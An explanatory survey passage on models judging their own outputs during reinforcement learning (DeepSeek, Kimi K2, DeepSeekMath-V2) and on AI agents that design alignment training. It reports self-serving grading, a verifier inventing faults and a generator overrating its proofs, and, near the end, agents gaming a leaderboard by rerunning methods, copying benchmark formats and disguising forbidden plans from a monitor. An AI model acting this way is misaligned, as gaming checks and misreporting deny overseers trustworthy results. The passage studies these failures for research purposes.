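DeepSeek's version developed from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a model compares two answers and chooses the one that better fits a written principle. These choices train a preference model, another name for a reward model, which then scores the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic needed no human labels about harm, though the method only partly replaced human feedback. One aim was to let developers change the objective by editing the principles instead of collecting new human labels.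 Constitutional AI is still a fixed preference method because the preference model does not change while the policy trains.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek applied the constitutional approach to tasks that no program can check, using DeepSeek-V3's own votes as feedback. The report claims a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, but its section on self-rewarding contains no figures. It also doesn't specify whether the voting model changed during training.

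Voting can cancel a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. A judge's scores can also reach the top of the scale. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 graded how well answers from three models met users' goals. Across three prompt styles, it gave its own answers averages of 4.92 to 5.00 out of 5, Qwen's 3.67 to 4.48, and Kimi's 3.70 to 4.33. The paper attributes this to self-serving bias, but the scores don't rule out that DeepSeek's answers were better.

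For self-training, having scores already near the maximum is a bigger problem than the bias. Changing the prompt style raised Qwen's average score by 0.33 and Kimi's by 0.38, but DeepSeek's by only 0.07. When a judge gives nearly all its own answers full marks, as happened in Meta-Rewarding, the scores provide little to learn from. Comparing answers directly avoids this limit.

### Kimi K2 and its critic

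Moonshot used such comparisons to train Kimi K2 in 2025. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 writes several answers and then acts as a critic, comparing them two at a time. It applies three sets of criteria:

- **Core criteria** cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
- **Prescriptive rules** aim to prevent reward hacking. They forbid opening compliments and sentences that explain why the answer is good.
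- **Task-specific criteria** come from Moonshot's data team, who wrote them for particular kinds of instruction.

The K2 recipe keeps the criteria fixed, unlike research methods that train a rubric writer alongside the policy. However, K2 partly determines how much weight each criterion gets. The weights a model applies can contradict the written criteria, as Gaebler and colleagues found with Gemma and sycophancy.

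Moonshot first trained K2 to act as a critic, using public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on K2's latest answers to tasks with checkable results. Moonshot hoped that a critic that improved on mathematics and code would also judge other answers better. Learning to spot a false step in a calculation might help the critic find a factual error in an essay, but it doesn't directly teach the critic whether a joke is funny. Moonshot also set a token budget for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it, which limits how long answers can grow if the critic prefers long ones.

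Moonshot acknowledges that its criteria may favour confident answers to questions that call for caution. It says the rules discourage hedging and the core criteria reward a single, decisive recommendation. The published rules don't mention hedging, so the critic may apply their ban on self-justification more broadly than the wording suggests. Checkable tasks might not correct this fault, because a confident tone is harmless when the answer is right.

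On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. Self-judging therefore didn't prevent K2 from producing answers that people liked. It's unclear whether self-judging helped, since Moonshot's description of the method includes no comparison with a frozen critic.

The recipe may have changed since then. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a successor trained on text and images together. Kimi (2026) has also announced K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, but left its training details to a technical report.

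### A trained verifier for mathematical proofs

A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade whole proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A score of 1 meant a complete proof, 0.5 meant minor errors, and 0 meant a fatal flaw.

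Rewarding the verifier only for matching these scores left a loophole: it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing faults that weren't there. Mathematicians then graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those grades to train a "meta-verifier" that rates whether the faults are real and justify the score. The proof generator has to grade its own proof too, so the two rewards are:

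```
verifier   =  format × ( 1 − |predicted score − expert score| ) × meta-rating

generator  =  format × [ 0.76 × proof score
                         + 0.24 × ( 1 − |own score − proof score| ) × meta-rating ]
```

Format is 1 when the output follows the required layout, and the proof score in the second formula comes from the verifier. A generator that writes a fatally flawed proof earns nothing if it gives the proof full marks, but 0.24 if it describes the flaws accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

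The generator needed this training because it tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find errors in them. This is direct evidence that a policy can be worse at judging its own work than a model trained specifically to judge.

In each iteration, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and then started the generator from its weights. The next verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The two roles therefore influenced each other between stages, but the generator could not change the verifier that was scoring it.

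Training also relied less on human labels over time. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several analyses, and the meta-verifier checked any faults they reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received full marks. The remaining proofs were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

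If each analysis independently has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that all 16 miss it is only about 3%. But if the verifier can't recognise the flaw at all, the proof gets full marks and becomes a training example that teaches the next verifier to accept the same mistake. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they give no figure.

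The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier supplied both this measure and part of the training reward. The competition results are more convincing because mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results relied on an extensive search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each. They show that the whole system works, but they don't measure how much updating the verifier contributed.

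### DeepSeek-V4 as its own reward model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger role for self-judging in a model family whose largest member has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek still uses programs and tests for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced the separate reward model with the policy itself, which grades answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to answer and to judge.

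DeepSeek claims that this makes scoring more robust and gives better results with only a small, diverse set of human annotations. In describing the method, DeepSeek doesn't say how many annotations it used or how it calculated the judge's reward. In the long mathematics runs, a few outside labels helped most when they targeted wrong votes, so the choice of examples may matter as much as their number.

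DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, partly through self-judging. It then trains the final model to match the predictions of more than ten specialists on text that the final model writes. The specialists' weights stay fixed during this second stage, which limits how directly the final model can affect its own training target. The final model can still copy a fault that a specialist learned by judging itself, but developers can test each specialist first.

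| Model | What changes with the policy | What the policy cannot change | Reported evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | The votes, if the voting model was updated | The written principles | Claimed gains in subjective evaluations |
| Kimi K2 | The critic and the weight it gives each criterion | The text of the criteria, the answer checks and the token budget | Rankings of the finished model |
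| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The verifier, between iterations | The grading criteria and the experts' existing scores | Experts' grades of the final proofs |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The judge, during specialist training | Human annotations, programs that check answers, and the fixed teachers in the final stage | Claimed gains with few annotations |

None of these descriptions includes a run with a frozen judge and everything else unchanged. The finished models differ from their predecessors and competitors in data, size and architecture, so benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of self-judging. The developers also report their own results and seldom publish failed runs. If a critic drifted and the team returned to an earlier checkpoint or rewrote the criteria, readers might never learn about it. The reports show that developers can use self-judging in successful models, but not how often it fails or how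 much human intervention it needs.

### Automated researchers that design the training

In a different arrangement, one model designs the training of another. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce faults in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. It followed *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), whose agent reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

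Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then writes up a training method before seeing how well it performs.
2. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules.
3. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the trained model and adds the result to a leaderboard.

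The agents could change the loss, the training data and how they edited the model's weights. They could not use benchmark data, copy answers from a stronger model, or change the tests. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 74% used text written by the target model itself. Of the methods for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. The agents therefore often arrived at fixed preference methods, much as DiscoPOP's search produced a fixed loss.

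The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the original result and a perfect one that training closed. Raising a result from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which discourages agents from ignoring a difficult one. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero overall.

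The agents worked on ten faults: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For all ten, the top method on the leaderboard also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also produced models that did better than the original in almost all tests with Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

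The check for lost abilities was weak. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a capability benchmark lay entirely below the original model's, so a drop of about 10 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

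Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas an agent that failed the capability check could try again. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each closed 40% of the gap and measurement noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear to close about 48%.

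Some agents deliberately exploited this kind of luck. A monitor flagged 39 methods as cheating, 26 of which involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. Others copied a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the count includes only cheating that the monitor caught.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Because fixing one fault can worsen another, Sonnet had to reduce all ten faults together. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with 2,400 examples, brought the model's Petri score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Petri scores also guided the search for the dataset, so part of the 65% score may be due to over-optimisation.

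Audits can also miss serious faults. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its auditing before release had not revealed how severe its models' misalignment was. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved. If an automated researcher is working to improve an audit score, fixing a fault that the audit can't detect won't raise that score.
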